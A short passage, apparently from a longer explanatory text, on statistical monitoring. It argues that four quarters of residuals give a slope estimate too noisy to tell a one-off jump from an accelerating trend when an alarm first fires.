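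Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend takes about as long. The slope of a line fitted to the residuals from four monitoring quarters has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations a quarter, even if the baseline trend is known exactly. That is nearly as large as the accelerations in the earlier examples, so when the alarm first sounds, you usually can't tell from the data whether the residual will keep growing.
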